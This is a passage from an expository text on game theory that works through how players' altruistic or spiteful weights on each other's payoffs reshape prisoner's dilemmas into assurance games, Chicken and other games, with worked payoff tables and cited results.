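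More radically, players could act on the moral preferences without having them. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, describes this idea of Sen's as acting on an "as-if" ranking, under which players who follow a moral rule and cooperate do better even by their true preferences. In the 5-4-2-0 game, two selfish players who both acted as if they had a weight of 1/2, and both expected cooperation, would get 4 each instead of 2. But each could get 5 by defecting while the other cooperated. An actual altruist with that weight has no such temptation, because defecting on a cooperator lowers their weighted payoff from 6 to 5. Selfish players therefore need a commitment to the rule that holds even when breaking it would raise their own payoff. Sen came to treat this kind of commitment as a motive separate from the pursuit of one's goals.

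### Where the assurance comes from

Two players who know each other's weights may still fail to cooperate. At w = 1/2, Row should cooperate only if Column is at least 1/3 likely to cooperate. Column's choice depends in the same way on what Column expects of Row, so Row has to consider Column's expectations as well as Column's altruism. If Row believes that Column expects Row to defect, Row has good reason to defect, even knowing that Column is altruistic.

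Talking beforehand can help, because an altruist in this game has a reason to keep a promise. Suppose Row promises to cooperate, and Column believes it and cooperates. Row then gets 6 by keeping the promise and 5 by breaking it, whereas a selfish Row in the original dilemma would get 4 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. The promise still doesn't prove that Row will cooperate. A Row who planned to defect might make the same promise, because Column's cooperation would raise Row's payoff from 3 to 5. The confidence Column needs in Row's cooperation depends on the weight, from just over a third at w = 1/2 to about 85% at w = 0.3.

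Hashidate proposes an experiment that could detect the two equilibria. Researchers would give separate groups the same payoffs and vary whether players can talk beforehand or how the instructions describe the game. If there are two equilibria, some groups should settle near high cooperation and others near low cooperation, instead of all settling near one intermediate rate.

A convention can provide assurance without any talk, because if everyone in a community knows that people there cooperate, each player has reason to expect cooperation and therefore to cooperate. Kaushik Basu's *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) points out that a convention can select the better of several equilibria by appealing only to each person's own interest. Basu's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the prospect of future rounds can make cooperation an equilibrium. When selfish players meet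 only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so each would have a reason to break a convention of cooperating. In the weighted game with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3, altruism makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and the convention only has to direct the players to it. But a convention of defecting would be just as self-sustaining, and no one could end it by cooperating alone.

Hammond's own proposal leaves the payoffs as they are and changes how people reason. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky used the term "quasi-magical thinking" for acting as if one's choice could influence something while knowing that it can't. If a selfish player in the 5-4-2-0 game acts as if the other were 90% likely to cooperate in response to cooperation and 10% likely in response to defection, cooperating seems to be worth 3.6 and defecting 2.3. Hammond calls this "rational folly". The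 reasoning is mistaken because the other player's choice is independent, and defecting brings more whatever that choice is. Altruists with a weight of 1/2 can reach the same outcome without the mistake if they trust each other.

Sen's later work offers another route, which Martins traces to a sense of shared identity. People who see themselves as a group can ask what "we" should do, rather than "what should I do, given what the other will do?" This leaves one consistent answer in the assurance game instead of two, because mutual cooperation is better for both players than any other pair of actions. Someone who reasons this way can still end up cooperating alone if the other player doesn't. At w = 1/2, though, cooperating is also the best response for an individual altruist if at least a third of the people they might meet reason as a group.

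## When temptation exceeds fear: one cooperates and the other defects

In the 6-4-1-0 game, altruists find it easier to cooperate with a defector, where the threshold is 1/5, than with a cooperator, where it is 1/2. Suppose again that both players have the same weight and know it. Below 1/5 defecting is dominant, and above 1/2 cooperating is dominant. At w = 1/3, between the two thresholds, the weighted payoffs are:

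| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 16/3, 16/3 | 2, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 6, 2 | 4/3, 4/3 |

If Column defects, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 4/3 by defecting, so Row cooperates. If Column cooperates, Row gets 16/3 by cooperating and 6 by defecting, so Row defects. In both cases, Row values Column's payoff at a third of Row's own. When Column defects, Row can give up 1 to give Column 5 more, which is worth 5/3 to Row. When Column cooperates, Row would have to give up 2 to give Column 4 more, which is worth only 4/3 to Row.

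Column reasons the same way, so the pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. This is Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, Taylor (1987) notes that positive altruism can turn a prisoner's dilemma into Chicken, an assurance game, or a game in which cooperation is dominant. Taylor adds that altruism can make cooperation dominant in Chicken but can never turn Chicken back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the 6-4-1-0 game, raising the weight from 1/3 to anything above 1/2 makes cooperation dominant.

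### Equal altruism, unequal payoffs

In either pure equilibrium, the defector receives a material payoff of 6 and the cooperator receives 0. Two selfish players would get 1 each, so the cooperator ends up materially worse off than if neither cared about the other. Each player gives the other's payoff a weight of 1/3. The cooperator could gain 1 by defecting, but doesn't because the defector would lose 5. The defector could raise the cooperator's payoff from 0 to 4 by cooperating, but doesn't because this would mean giving up 2. The two players are equally altruistic but behave differently because each is responding to a different action.

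Both players would rather be the defector. At w = 1/3, the defector's weighted payoff is 6 and the cooperator's is 2. In general the difference is (1 − w)(T − S), so altruism reduces their disagreement over who defects but ends it only when w reaches 1. Taylor, writing about Chicken among larger groups, calls that game's outcome "ill-determined" for this reason. Risk dominance can't select between the two equilibria, because they differ only in which player defects.

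If one player cared more than the other, that might settle who gives way. Players with equal weights need some other difference. For example, Row could move first, or visibly commit to defecting before Column chooses, and Column then does best to cooperate. Merely announcing an intention to defect can also work, since if Column believes the announcement, Row gets 6 by defecting and 16/3 by cooperating. But Column can make the same announcement, and if both defect, each gets 4/3, which is less than either would get by cooperating while the other defects. A promise to cooperate helps altruists in the assurance game, but here it gives Column a reason to defect.

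The players could divide the roles more fairly by tossing a coin that both can see. If heads means that Row cooperates and Column defects, and tails means the reverse, neither player gains by ignoring the coin. Before the toss, each has an expected payoff of 3, although one of them still ends up with 0.

The players could do slightly better with a trusted mediator. Suppose the mediator picks mutual cooperation or one of the two pure equilibria, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player only their own part. A player told to defect knows that the other will cooperate, so defecting is best. A player told to cooperate knows that the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. At w = 1/3, that player is indifferent between the two actions, so following the advice is a best response. Each player gets (4 + 0 + 6)/3, or about 3.33, on average. The game theorist Robert Aumann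 called this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium.

*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) found that players can also sort themselves into roles through experience. The money payoffs alone made the game Chicken. Two hawks got 0 each, two doves got 9 each, and a hawk facing a dove got 15 while the dove got 3. In each of eight sessions, 10 or 12 students played two-minute periods in which they could switch between hawk and dove at any time and earned money continuously. In half the periods, everyone played against everyone else. In the other half, the experimenters divided the students into two groups, and each student played only against the other group. The instructions described both arrangements, but the students did not know which one was in force.

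When everyone played everyone, the share of hawks settled close to two thirds, the mixed equilibrium. With two groups, play moved clearly towards one group of hawks and one of doves, even though a hawk earned 15 and a dove only 3 when they met. The computer assigned the starting choices at random, and these helped predict which group would become the doves. For example, if more than two thirds of one group started as hawks and fewer than two thirds of the other did, theory predicted that the first group would end up as the hawks.

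The students had two minutes to adjust to each other, while players in a one-shot game have to choose without seeing what the other does. These players could still take different roles if they shared a convention, such as the younger giving way to the older. Without such a difference between them, they have no reason to expect one of them in particular to give way.

### Both players mix

In the mixed equilibrium, both players use the same probabilities, so nobody has to decide who gives way. For the 6-4-1-0 game, the formula for the probability of cooperating gives

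q = (5w − 1)/(1 + w).

At w = 1/3, q is 1/2. A player facing that probability gets 11/3 either way, because cooperating is better by 2/3 against a defector and worse by 2/3 against a cooperator. All four outcomes are then equally likely, and each player's average material payoff is (4 + 0 + 6 + 1)/4 = 2.75. For any q, the average is 4q² + 6q(1 − q) + (1 − q)², which simplifies to 1 + 4q − q². Both numbers rise with the weight:

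| Weight | Probability of cooperating | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | 1.76 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.75 |
| 3/7 | 4/5 | 3.56 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 4 |

Hashidate gives the same rising probabilities for dilemmas in which temptation exceeds fear, but leaves out the two pure equilibria, in which one player cooperates and the other defects. The omission makes the rise look like the only possible effect of altruism.

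At w = 1/3, mixing gives each player more on average than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, but less than the 3 they would average with the coin or the 4 they would get from mutual cooperation. The coin prevents mutual defection, which happens a quarter of the time when the players mix independently, but it also prevents mutual cooperation, which produces a total of 8, compared with 6 when only one player cooperates. As w rises, mutual cooperation becomes more common and mutual defection less common among players who mix independently. Above a weight of about 0.36, they average more than 3 and no longer benefit from the coin.

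Raising the temptation payoff T can make these players cooperate more or less, depending on their weight. If T rises from 6 to 7, players with a weight of 1/5 go from never cooperating to cooperating about 8% of the time. Cooperating with a defector now raises the defector's payoff by 6 instead of 5, so it becomes worthwhile at a lower weight. At a weight of 2/5, the same change reduces cooperation from 71% to 50%, because the higher gain from defecting on a cooperator matters more when the other player cooperates often. Hashidate derives both effects.

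The mixed equilibrium requires players to correctly anticipate each other's probabilities. Two strangers who each treat the other as equally likely to cooperate or defect would both cooperate if their weight were 0.4, and get 4 each. With a weight of 0.3, both would defect and get 1 each. Neither outcome is an equilibrium, because each player would have preferred to switch had they known the other's choice.

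### Strategic substitutes

In the 5-4-2-0 game, an altruist has more reason to cooperate when the other player is likely to cooperate. In the 6-4-1-0 game, an altruist has less. Economists call the actions strategic complements in the first game and strategic substitutes in the second. The weight needed to make cooperating worthwhile depends on q, the probability that the other player cooperates, and Hashidate's formula for it becomes

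w = (1 + q)/(5 − q)

in the 6-4-1-0 game. A player who is certain that the other will defect needs a weight of only 1/5. One who thinks cooperation and defection equally likely needs 1/3, and one who is certain of cooperation needs 1/2. The other's cooperation raises the cost of cooperating from 1 to 2 and lowers the benefit it provides from 5 to 4. An altruist is therefore most willing to help where help is most needed, and it is this willingness that a defector can exploit.

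Bergstrom (1993), in *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings*, defines substitutes by comparing the players' total payoffs. In the 6-4-1-0 game, the total is 6 if one player cooperates and the other defects. If a coin flip decides whether both cooperate or both defect, the total is 8 or 2, which averages 5. The actions are substitutes because 6 is more than this average. For a prisoner's dilemma, the condition is T + S > R + P, which is the same as temptation exceeding fear.

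Bergstrom applies this to siblings, whose relatedness gives a weight of 1/2, and finds dilemmas in which neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is an equilibrium under inclusive fitness. An example is T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, where the thresholds are 1/4 and 2/3. These games still have equilibria in which one sibling cooperates and the other defects, so Bergstrom's description of them as having no pure equilibrium is true only of equilibria in which both siblings do the same thing. But a population can't play the unequal equilibria if everyone carries the same gene and siblings have no distinct roles to which the gene could respond.

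In such a population, a gene could instead set a probability of cooperating. Under inclusive fitness, half-siblings, with a weight of 1/4, would cooperate 20% of the time in the 6-4-1-0 game and average 1.76. This is also an equilibrium under Grafen's measure, in which carriers of a rare gene meet their own strategy with probability r. With r = 1/4, a mutant that always defects averages 1.75, one that always cooperates averages 1.6, and any other probability besides 20% also averages less than 1.76. Bergstrom proves for siblings that whenever actions are substitutes, a symmetric equilibrium under inclusive fitness is also one under Grafen's measure. The two measures therefore do not conflict here as they do in the 5-4-2-0 game.

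### More altruism never lowers the symmetric payoff

Milchtaich proves that in a symmetric two-action game where the actions are substitutes, raising the weight both players place on each other's payoff never lowers their material payoff at the symmetric equilibrium, where both use the same strategy. The result holds for weights above −1 and up to 1. In the 6-4-1-0 game, each player's material payoff at this equilibrium is 1 for weights up to 1/5, rises to 4 as the weight increases to 1/2, and stays at 4 for higher weights.

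The proof relies on the symmetric equilibrium being stable. By definition, no alternative strategy does better against the equilibrium strategy. With substitutes, any alternative does worse than the equilibrium strategy against an opponent who also uses that alternative. The equilibrium strategy therefore does better on average against an opponent equally likely to use either one, so it passes Milchtaich's stability test against every alternative.

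Comparing players with weights of 1/4 and 1/3, who cooperate 20% and 50% of the time, shows how stability leads to the result. Let A be the average change in a player's own material payoff when they move from 20% to 50% and the other player is equally likely to be using either probability. Let B be the average change in the other player's payoff from the same move. In the 6-4-1-0 game, A is −0.405 and B is 1.395. The less altruistic player prefers 20%, so A + B/4 must be negative, and the more altruistic player prefers 50%, so A + B/3 must be positive. Both can be true only if B is positive. When both players move, each one's payoff changes by A from their own move and by B from the other's. Since A + B/3 and B are both positive, A + B is also positive. In this game A + B is 0.99, which is the increase in each player's payoff from 1.76 to 2.75. The same argument works for any two weights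 up to 1 whose equilibrium strategies differ.

Stability also depends on whether the players can move in opposite directions. If both start to cooperate 60% of the time at w = 1/3, defecting becomes better by about 0.13, which pushes them back towards 50%. But if Row moves to 60% and Column to 40%, Row has reason to cooperate still more and Column still less, so they move towards the equilibrium in which Row cooperates and Column defects. Oprea and colleagues' two groups separated in this way, which a single group could not do.

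Milchtaich's result does not cover the pure equilibria, where more altruism can leave a pair or one of its members worse off. Two players with a weight of 1/4 who toss a coin to decide which of them defects average 3 each, while two players with a weight of 1/3 who mix independently average 2.75. If a shared weight rises from 1/3 to above 1/2, a player who had been defecting on a cooperator drops from 6 to 4, while the cooperator rises from 0 to 4.

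## When players care about the other as much as themselves, or more

At w = 1, each player's weighted payoff is the total of the two material payoffs, so a single number describes each outcome for both:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2R | T + S |
| **Row defects** | T + S | 2P |

Players who care about the other as much as themselves both rank the outcomes by total payoff. The outcome with the largest total is always an equilibrium, because neither player can improve on it. The totals for mutual cooperation, one-sided cooperation and mutual defection are 8, 5 and 4 in the 5-4-2-0 game, and 8, 6 and 2 in the 6-4-1-0 game. In both games, cooperating raises the total whatever the other player does.

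In some dilemmas, cooperating lowers the players' total payoff. This happens against a defector if T + S is below 2P, and against a cooperator if T + S is above 2R. Both conditions can't hold in the same dilemma, because R is larger than P, but either one can keep two players who care about each other as much as themselves from reaching the largest total.

### When cooperating alone lowers the total

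*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) uses a dilemma with T = 22, R = 21, P = 20 and S = 1. Cooperating with a defector lowers a player's own payoff by 19 and raises the other's by only 2, so the threshold against a defector is 9.5. The threshold against a cooperator is 1/20. At w = 1, each player values the total payoff, which is 42 if both cooperate, 40 if both defect and 23 if only one cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria.

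Two players with w = 1 agree that the total of 42 from mutual cooperation is best, but if each expects the other to defect, each does best to defect as well. In every prisoner's dilemma, a player with w = 1 does better by cooperating when the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, because 2R + (T + S) is always more than (T + S) + 2P. In this game, that player does better by cooperating if the other is more than 17/36, or about 47%, likely to cooperate. Alger and Weibull's moralist with k = 1 would cooperate whatever the other was expected to do, since that player compares only the 21 each gets if both cooperate with the 20 each gets if both defect.

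Hill and colleagues study a large population instead of a single pair. If a share u of the population cooperates and people meet at random, the average payoff is 18u² − 17u + 20. Selfish members always defect. Altruists choose whichever action raises the average, so they make the same choices they would with a weight of 1 on the other player's payoff.

If everyone is an altruist, the population has three equilibria. Everyone can defect and get 20, or everyone can cooperate and get 21. In the third, 47% cooperate and the average payoff is 15.99, which is the lowest average at any level of cooperation and about 20% less than if everyone defected. It is an equilibrium only because slightly more or less cooperation makes almost no difference to the average near this minimum, so altruists are indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

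This mixed state is unstable, like the mixed equilibrium of the 5-4-2-0 game, so a small drift in either direction would lead all the altruists to cooperate or all to defect. Hill and colleagues leave stability to future work, but a population of altruists would probably not stay at the 20% loss for long.

A loss can last, however, if some members are selfish. Suppose 60% of the population are altruists who all cooperate, while the selfish 40% defect. The altruists get 13 on average and the selfish members 21.2, so the overall average is 16.28. An altruist who switched to defecting would lower the total by 4.6 on average, so none wants to switch, even though the average would return to 20 if everyone defected. Small changes do not upset this equilibrium, because both groups strictly prefer what they are doing. Such an equilibrium, with an average below 20, exists whenever altruists make up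 between 47% and 94% of the population.

Hill and colleagues prove that the average payoff must be a convex function of the share who cooperate (its curve must bend upwards) for altruists to make a population worse off than selfish players would. In a prisoner's dilemma, this requires fear to exceed temptation.

### When the total is largest with one defector

Now let T = 10, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. The players' total payoff is 10 if exactly one defects, 8 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Hashidate excludes dilemmas like this by assuming that 2R is greater than T + S.

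Cooperating is better against a defector when w is above 1/9 and against a cooperator when w is above 3/2, so at w = 1 each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Neither minds who gets the 10, but they need some way to decide. If they follow a coin flip that both can see, each gets 5 on average. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) suggests the same solution for a game in which two players get 100 and 200 if they act differently but at most 10 each if they act alike.

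Without a coin or a convention, the players may each choose at random. The probability of cooperating in the mixed equilibrium is

q = (9w − 1)/(5(1 + w)),

and each player's average material payoff is 1 + 8q − 5q².

| Weight | Probability of cooperating | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 2.95 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| 5/4 | 0.91 | 4.14 |
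| 3/2 | 1 | 4 |

The payoff rises until w = 1 and then falls, as Milchtaich's theorem for strategic substitutes implies. A player with a weight above 3/2 would give up 6 to give a cooperator 4 more. When both players have weights this high, they always cooperate and get 4 each, so both would be materially better off if both cared a little less.

The 80% probability at w = 1 is also the one the players would pick if they had to choose a single probability for both to use. Istrate calls a player who chooses this way a mixed Kantian agent. In a similar example from Hill and colleagues, with T = 6, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, a population of altruists settles at 75% cooperation and averages a payoff of 3.125, slightly more than the 3 that each would get if everyone cooperated.

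### The same payoff at w and 1/w

In the table, weights of 2/3 and 3/2 give the same payoff, and so do 4/5 and 5/4. Cheon (2003), in *Altruistic Duality in Evolutionary Game Theory*, proves that reciprocal weights give the same payoff in any symmetric two-player game, as long as the mixed equilibrium exists at both weights. Cheon gives a player's own payoff a weight of 1 − κ and the other's a weight of κ, so w = κ/(1 − κ), and the payoff is the same at κ and 1 − κ.

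The proof uses the fact that a player with weight 1/w has the priorities of a player with weight w, but with the two payoffs swapped. Consider the sum

Row's payoff + 2/3 × Column's payoff.

A Row who gives Column's payoff a weight of 2/3 wants to maximize Row's payoff plus 2/3 of Column's. A Column who gives Row's payoff a weight of 3/2 wants to maximize the same sum, because Column's payoff plus 3/2 of Row's is 3/2 times that sum.

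The average payoff is 4 both in the equilibrium at w = 2/3, where each player cooperates 60% of the time, and in the equilibrium at w = 3/2, where each always cooperates. The payoffs are equal because of the sum of Row's payoff and 2/3 of Column's, which Row maximizes at w = 2/3 and Column maximizes, scaled by 3/2, at w = 3/2. If Column cooperates 60% of the time, Row is indifferent at w = 2/3, so the sum has the same average whatever Row does. If Row always cooperates, Column is indifferent at w = 3/2, so the sum has the same average whatever Column does. These two averages must be equal, because both apply when Row always cooperates and Column cooperates 60% of the time. Their shared value is 6.67. When both players cooperate with the same probability, the average sum is 5/3 of a player's average payoff, so that payoff is 4 in both equilibria.

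The payoff in the mixed equilibrium therefore has a peak or a low point at w = 1. Cheon's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, has a peak there. Players cooperate 75% of the time and average 1.125, compared with 1 if both always cooperate. Hill and colleagues' dilemma with T = 22 has a low point. Its mixed equilibrium gives 16.67 at w = 1/2 and w = 2, but only 15.99 at w = 1.

The duality would also imply that completely selfish players and completely altruistic players get the same payoff. Cheon points out that this does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because neither kind of player has a mixed equilibrium there. Selfish players defect and get P each, while players who care only about each other cooperate and get R each.

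### Dilemmas that altruists face

Altruism can remove a prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs are in money, but altruists might still face one when the payoffs include their concern for each other. C. L. Sheng claimed in 1994 to have solved the dilemma by assuming that the players feel sympathy. Tilley (1996), in *Prisoner's dilemma from a moral point of view*, takes Sheng to mean that dilemmas arise only between people with little or no sympathy for each other, and rejects this claim.

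Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, gives an example in which altruism creates the dilemma. Two players choose between actions that could be called claiming and yielding, with these payoffs in dollars:

| | Column claims | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row claims** | 20, 20 | 40, 0 |
| **Row yields** | 0, 40 | 19, 19 |

Selfish players have no problem here. Claiming is dominant, and both get $20. Now suppose each player gives a weight of .45 to their own money and .55 to the other's, which corresponds to w = 11/9, or about 1.22. If Row yields while Column claims, Row's payoff is .45 × 0 + .55 × 40 = 22. The full table becomes:

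| | Column claims | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row claims** | 20, 20 | 18, 22 |
| **Row yields** | 22, 18 | 19, 19 |

Yielding is now dominant, since it gives a player 22 instead of 20 if the other claims, and 19 instead of 18 if the other yields. Both players therefore yield and get 19, although each would get 20 if both claimed. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which yielding corresponds to defecting.

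With weights of .5 each, both players value mutual yielding at 19 and every other outcome at 20. Because they rank all outcomes alike, they cannot be in a prisoner's dilemma, where one player's best outcome is the other's worst. The same reasoning rules out a dilemma in any game with equal weights. Moore's *The Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions that the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins thought the dilemma could arise for moral agents who give equal weight to their own and the other's preferences. It cannot if both players measure those preferences on the same scale.

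Tilley calls the protection that equal weights provide "very tenuous", because a small change in the weights removes it. In this game, the dilemma appears as soon as the weight on the other's money exceeds .525. In fact, for every w other than 1 there is some money game that becomes a prisoner's dilemma:

- If w is below 1, a donation game works, provided its threshold c/b lies between w and 1. Two players with a weight of 0.9 who can each pay $1 to give the other $1.05 will both refuse, and each misses out on 5 cents.
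- If w is above 1, the gift has to be wasteful. Two players with a weight of 11/9 who can each pay $11 to give the other $10 will both pay, because each values the other's $10 at $12.22. Each ends up $1 poorer.

Sheng's claim is plausible if one starts from a particular money game. In the 5-4-2-0 game, for example, any weight above 2/3 on the other player's payoff makes cooperation dominant. But it does not follow that one high degree of sympathy removes every dilemma. Tilley replies that Sheng overlooked the games that become dilemmas when the players are altruists.

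Even equal weights do not guarantee a good result, as another of Tilley's games shows. Both players get $9 if they both claim or if they both yield. If only one claims, that player gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players both claim and get $9 each. Players with equal weights want only to match each other, but cannot tell which action the other will choose. If they don't match, they get $10 between them instead of $18.

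Tilley uses these results to answer the common complaint that the prisoner's dilemma has little bearing on real life because real people care about others. Few people give another person exactly the same weight as themselves, so caring about others does not rule out dilemmas. This is a good answer, though invented games cannot show how often dilemmas occur. Dilemmas like Tilley's claiming game also require players to care more about the other than about themselves. People who care somewhat less about strangers than about themselves are more likely to face the ordinary kind, in which they give the other player too little weight, given the payoffs, to make cooperating worthwhile.

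### Caring only for the other

As w grows, a player's own payoff matters less, and in the limit the player cares only about the other's. Such a pure altruist cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating always raises the other's payoff. Two pure altruists therefore never both defect, even in Hill and colleagues' dilemma. But when T is 10 and R is 4, they get 4 each, though they could average 5 each by tossing a coin to decide which of them defects.

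Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011), in *Mutual support in games*, link pure altruism to an idea that the mathematician Claude Berge introduced in 1957. In a Berge equilibrium, no player would do better if the other players changed their actions. Colman and colleagues illustrate this altruism with a married couple, a jazz lover and a classical music lover, who buy each other a recording for their anniversary. Each chooses the other's favourite kind of music, although they will both have to listen to it.

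Colman and colleagues prove that the Berge equilibria of a two-player game are the Nash equilibria of the same game with the players' payoffs swapped. After the swap in the 5-4-2-0 game, Row gets 4 by cooperating with a cooperator and 0 by defecting. Against a defector, Row gets 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperating is dominant, so mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium, as it is in every prisoner's dilemma.

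Swapping payoffs can also turn a harmless game into a dilemma. In an example from Colman and colleagues, two players get 3 each if both choose C and 2 each if both choose D. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets 4 and the other gets 1. Selfish players both choose C and get 3 each, while pure altruists both choose D and get 2 each. Tilley's claiming game has the same structure, so pure altruists would yield and get $19 each instead of $20.

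A stricter definition, which Colman and colleagues call the Berge–Vaisman equilibrium, excludes outcomes like these by requiring that each player get at least as much as they could guarantee themselves whatever the others did. In Tilley's game, claiming guarantees $20, so mutual yielding at $19 is excluded. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma still qualifies, because defecting guarantees a player only P.

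Moore gives a grimmer example of a dilemma for pure altruists, first published in 1985 as "The Martyr's Dilemma". A grenade lands between A and B, with C some distance away. If A and B both jump clear, all three are injured. If only one lies on the grenade, that one dies, the other is injured and C is unharmed. If both lie on it, both are seriously injured and C is unharmed. A and B each care only about what happens to the other two people. If B jumps clear, A prefers to lie on the grenade, so that one of the others is injured instead of two. If B lies on it, A prefers to do the same, so that B is seriously injured instead of dead. B reasons in the same way, so both lie on the grenade. Yet each would have preferred that both jump clear, because each considers a serious injury to one of the other two people worse than lesser injuries to both.

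Powers and colleagues object that pure altruism is logically inconsistent unless it comes with some selfishness. This objection applies if each player wants only for the other's wishes to come true, because then neither has a definite wish to fulfil. Players who care about each other's money avoid this problem, because the amounts of money do not depend on what anyone wishes.

In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026), Savva, Lombardi and Jain distinguish Berge equilibrium from altruistic preferences. In a Berge equilibrium, players keep their ordinary preferences but act for each other's benefit. Savva and colleagues ask whether a planner who does not know people's preferences could rely on such behaviour when designing an institution, such as a voting system. The planner wants a game whose Berge equilibria always produce exactly the outcomes that some rule prescribes. They prove that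 if people may rank the options in any strict order, and the rule must never choose an option when everyone prefers another, then the rule must always give one particular person their favourite. The same restriction applies with two self-interested players. With three or more self-interested players, the planner can use other rules, including one in which one person chooses which of the others will decide.

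## Spite: defection stays dominant and the incentive for it grows

Defecting always costs the other player something. It takes R − S from a cooperator and T − P from a defector, and a spiteful player counts these losses as gains. Subtracting the weighted payoff of cooperating from that of defecting gives

against a cooperator: (T + wS) − (1 + w)R = T − R − w(R − S)
against a defector: (1 + w)P − (S + wT) = P − S − w(T − P).

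When w is negative, −w is the positive number |w|, so the gains from defecting are

T − R + |w|(R − S) and P − S + |w|(T − P).

All four differences are positive in every prisoner's dilemma, so at every negative weight both gains from defecting are larger than the T − R and P − S that a selfish player would get. Defection is therefore strictly dominant. In the 5-4-2-0 game, the gains are 1 and 2 for a selfish player, and 3 and 3.5 for a player with a weight of −1/2.

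The proof doesn't depend on the other player's weight, so a spiteful player defects against anyone. Two spiteful players get P each, the same as two selfish players, so spite doesn't lower their material payoffs as long as nobody tries to make them cooperate.

### The price of cooperation

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs at w = −1/2 are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
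|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −2.5, 3.5 |
| **Row defects** | 3.5, −2.5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gains Row 2.5 whatever Column does, compared with 1 for a selfish Row. The extra 1.5 is half of the 3 that Column loses. Row's gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is only 1, compared with 2 for a selfish Row, because Column's gain of 2 now counts against it. In general, the gain from defecting is c + |w|b, and the gain from mutual cooperation is (1 + w)(b − c):

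| Weight | Gain from defecting | Gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1/4 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| −1/2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 |
| −3/2 | 5.5 | −1 |

A fine deters defection only if it exceeds the gain from defecting. A fine of 1.5 would make selfish players cooperate, but two players with a weight of −1/2 would still defect and pay it, leaving each with −1.5 instead of 0. Deterring them takes a fine above 2.5. If the defector has to pay the fine to the other player, anything above 1.67 is enough, because a spiteful defector also dislikes seeing the other receive the money. Each unit paid then lowers the defector's utility by 1.5 instead of 1.

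A reward for cooperating must also exceed 2.5 per player, so a sponsor would have to pay more than 5 in total to raise the players' combined payoff from the game by 4. Selfish players would require a total of just over 2. Spiteful players also have less reason to pay for enforcement themselves. A selfish Row would give up as much as 2 to replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation, while a Row with a weight of −1/2 who had to pay alone would give up at most 1.

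### Caring only about the difference

At w = −1, only the zero-sum part of the game is left, and a player's weighted payoff is their own material payoff minus the other's. The 5-4-2-0 game becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Any two-player game becomes zero-sum when the players care only about relative payoffs, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting then gains a player T − S over cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally good to such players because both leave them level, so they no longer have a shared reason to regret defecting.

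When w is below −1, both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. At w = −3/2, a player in the 5-4-2-0 game values mutual cooperation at −2 and mutual defection at −1. Moving from mutual cooperation to mutual defection lowers each player's material payoff by 2, and each player values the other's loss at 3, which outweighs their own. Defection is still dominant and now leads to the outcome both players prefer, so the dilemma disappears, although each still gets a material payoff of 2 instead of 4.

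Relative payoffs matter in biology because, in a small population, an animal can spread its genes by holding its rivals back as well as by doing well itself. Milchtaich notes that relatedness can even be negative there, when two animals are less closely related than the average pair. John Morgan and Kenneth Steiglitz proposed a model of selection in which a strategy spreads if its users outscore the opponents they meet. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes their intermediate version, which subtracts β times the opponent's payoff from the player's own, where β is a "degree of spite" between 0 and 1. This is the weighted game with w = −β. Defection wins in a prisoner's dilemma at every β, so the degree of spite affects only how strongly selection favours it.

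### Dilemmas that spite creates

Spite can also prevent cooperation that selfish players could sustain. Let R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting on a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff from 4 to 3. Selfish players are in an assurance game. At w = −1/2 the payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1.5, 3 |
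| **Row defects** | 3, −1.5 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. By defecting on a cooperator, Row gives up 1 but takes 4 from Column, which is worth 2 to Row. Defecting is the better reply to a cooperator when 4|w| is more than 1, which for negative weights means w is below −1/4. It is the better reply to a defector at every negative weight, and both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection when w is above −1. The weighted game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for all weights between −1 and −1/4. Two selfish players who trust each other get 4 each, while two players with a weight in this range get 2 each.

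Milder spite leaves mutual cooperation as an equilibrium but makes it harder to reach. A player should cooperate only if the probability that the other will cooperate is at least

q = (2 − w)/(3 + 3w).

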